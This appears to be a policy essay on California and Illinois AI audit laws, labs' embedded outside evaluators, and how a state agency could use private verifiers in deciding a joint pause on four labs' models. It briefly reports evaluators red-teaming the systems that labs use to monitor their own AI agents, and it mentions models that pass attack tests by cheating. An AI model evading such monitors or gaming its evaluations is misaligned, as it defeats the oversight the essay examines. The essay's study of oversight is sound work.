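California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, deals with independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, originally envisioned that companies would volunteer for certification in return for protection from some legal claims.

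The enacted law offers companies much less. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for recognising these organisations. Each organisation must then report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to report what it finds in developers' models.

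The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which is a sensible way to write auditing standards. But if such a group proposed a capability threshold for the four labs and officials adopted it without reviewing it, the labs would have set the threshold themselves.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and no one has to send the state a copy. The Government Operations Agency can investigate a bad auditor and remove it from the register, but it has no duty to act on a bad audit result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an earlier version, said the register would prepare for audits that later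 laws might require. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", so those laws may come soon.

Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in the House, and the governor signed it in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. In these frameworks, labs explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they set their own thresholds. An auditor could probably confirm that a lab had followed its framework without considering whether the thresholds were sensible.

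The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a lab breaking its own framework. The Act tells officials to review the safety incidents that labs report, but it does not tell them to review the audits.

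### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than these laws when they pledged in September to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

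OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

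Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank supervisors answer to the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose these evaluators and negotiated what they may see and publish.

| | Who chooses the verifier | What it examines | Who pays | Must officials act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
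| California SB 813 | The state recognises organisations, and a developer may hire one | The risks of an AI system | The developer may pay, at market rates | No |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from the state's register | Controls needed to comply with state law | The law allows reasonable pay and does not say from whom | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the rules on its safety framework | The developer may pay | No |
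| Embedded evaluators | The lab | Whatever the lab and the evaluator agree | Anthropic pays one firm, and some nonprofits would pay their own way | No |

### Why a verifier's approval is not the state's

State recognition of a private body does not turn its decisions into the state's decisions. Wisconsin licensed the title insurers' rating bureau, but the Supreme Court still held that the state had not actively supervised the bureau's rates. Likewise, recognizing a verifier under SB 813 would not make its decision to stop a model the state's decision. SB 813 provides that it does not amount to state endorsement of any AI system, and AB 1405 provides the same about auditors. A plaintiff suing the four labs would quote both provisions as disclaimers of state responsibility.

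Elhauge's test requires an official who is both disinterested and politically accountable. Even a perfectly impartial verifier would fail it. The verifier might have no stake in any lab, but voters did not elect it, and no elected official appointed it to decide how long customers should wait for a model.

The agency can still get its facts from outside sources. In 2015, FTC staff accepted that a supervisor could use a licensing board's record, as long as the supervisor assessed the proposal itself. An independent verifier's record should be at least as good as one from a board of dentists with a stake in the outcome. No court has ruled on the use of AI verifiers, so this is an inference, but it seems fairly safe.

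The agency can't adopt a finding it doesn't understand. Kentucky's regulator did this with the movers' interstate rates. An official would be doing much the same by pausing B's model because a verifier had marked it "failed", without knowing how the verifier had counted cheating.

A verifier's report would have a different role under each of the three views of active supervision. On the demanding view, the agency would probably have to obtain the underlying test record and explain in its written decision why it believed the report. On the flexible view, it might be enough for one technically competent official to read the report, question the verifier and record the answers. A sceptic would point out that a verifier adds another contract and another set of emails for a plaintiff to search, but the agency's review would be much easier to challenge without any technical evidence.

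### The case for using private verifiers

Speed is probably the best reason to use independent auditors. Officials might have only a day or two to decide whether B's model should wait, and an evaluator already stationed at A can start work at once. The Illinois audits would not help because they happen only once a year, so the state would need a standing arrangement.

Private evaluators also have skills that states lack. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about seven times the yearly budget of the federal testing centre, CAISI, though the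 commitments may cover more than one year.

### The case against

All of these arrangements allow the company being audited to pay its auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois Act forbid payments that depend on the result, but an Illinois auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason not to displease its client. The agency could remove most of this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and paying it out of fees from the labs. There is a precedent for such fees in Illinois, which will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act starting in 2027.

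Other business ties are harder to deal with. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

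The objection is stronger for a joint pause than for an ordinary audit. If a verifier's parent company earns money from A's products, the parent may gain when B has to hold back a competing model. Nothing suggests that Faculty would bias a finding for this reason. But the Supreme Court does not let people who compete in a market supervise it, and a state would be unwise to give a verifier with such a stake even an informal say over B's release. The Illinois Act bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, which might not cover a joint sales venture. AB 1405 gives better protection because it bars any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

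#### Staff who know too much

A verifier that tests all four labs' models will know their scores and perhaps their launch dates. The labs are already worried about this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about having lab employees watch the evaluators, and about barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from simultaneously working at another.

Barring labs from sharing a verifier would protect their secrets but make the pause harder to review. If one verifier gave Lab A's model a score of 31 and another gave Lab B's model a 24, the agency couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the testers. A single verifier with a separate team for each lab would be better. The teams could share a test procedure but would send their results only to the agency.

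People can also move between auditors and the companies they audit. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning someone to a company where that person worked on the same subject in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at A as soon as the audit ends. For joint pauses, a state should probably restore the 12-month ban and apply it to all four labs, since someone who had just tested A's unreleased model would be very useful to B.

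Even auditors with good access depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agency should insist on hearing such evidence in confidence.

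### Dividing the work on the four labs' pause

An independent auditor can do part of the state's review if it reports what the models can do and how sure it is of its findings, and the agency decides whether a pause fits the state's policy and explains its decision.

| Question | The verifier reports | The agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Has A's model crossed the threshold? | The score, its uncertainty, and how it changes with the harness and the treatment of cheating | Whether the result is good enough to justify a pause |
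| Must B's model wait too? | B's score on the same test, and whether A's method of attack works with B's model | Whether the danger justifies stopping B, after hearing from B |
| Is 90 days the right length? | How long the known flaws are likely to take to fix | The length, after weighing safety against the cost to customers |
| Can the pause end early? | Whether A's new safeguards survive an attack | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

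The agency can't leave the first question to the verifier. Suppose A's model succeeds in 31 of the 50 simulated attacks, just over the threshold of 30. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that a customer might try, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 24 to 37 successes, so the model's true success rate could easily be below the threshold. A verifier can calculate that range, but it can't decide whether the state should stop the model anyway. That depends on whether a needless 90-day delay is worse than releasing a model that helps people break into hospitals, and the legislature gave that choice to the agency.

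Some questions are partly technical and partly about which risks worry state officials, such as whether to count an attack that succeeded by cheating. The verifier should report the score with and without such attacks and let officials choose which score to use, preferably before they know which lab the choice will hurt.

The agency itself would still have to collect the evidence about customers, competition and the labs' reasons. Its economists and lawyers can do this while the verifier tests the models.

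To allow this arrangement, a statute on joint safety agreements would have to change several features of the existing laws. The agency should choose the verifier. The verifier should send its full report straight to the agency, since officials can't weigh evidence that a lab has blacked out. Officials should be able to order more tests, rerun a sample of the tests themselves and reject the verifier's conclusions.

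The verifier should probably not recommend whether to pause. A recommendation would do no legal harm if officials thought it through, but a busy official might simply copy it. If the agency had agreed with every recommendation for three years, a plaintiff would compare its approvals to the stamps on Arizona's title insurance filings. The labs would then have to rebut the comparison by citing the questions officials had asked and the tests they had ordered.
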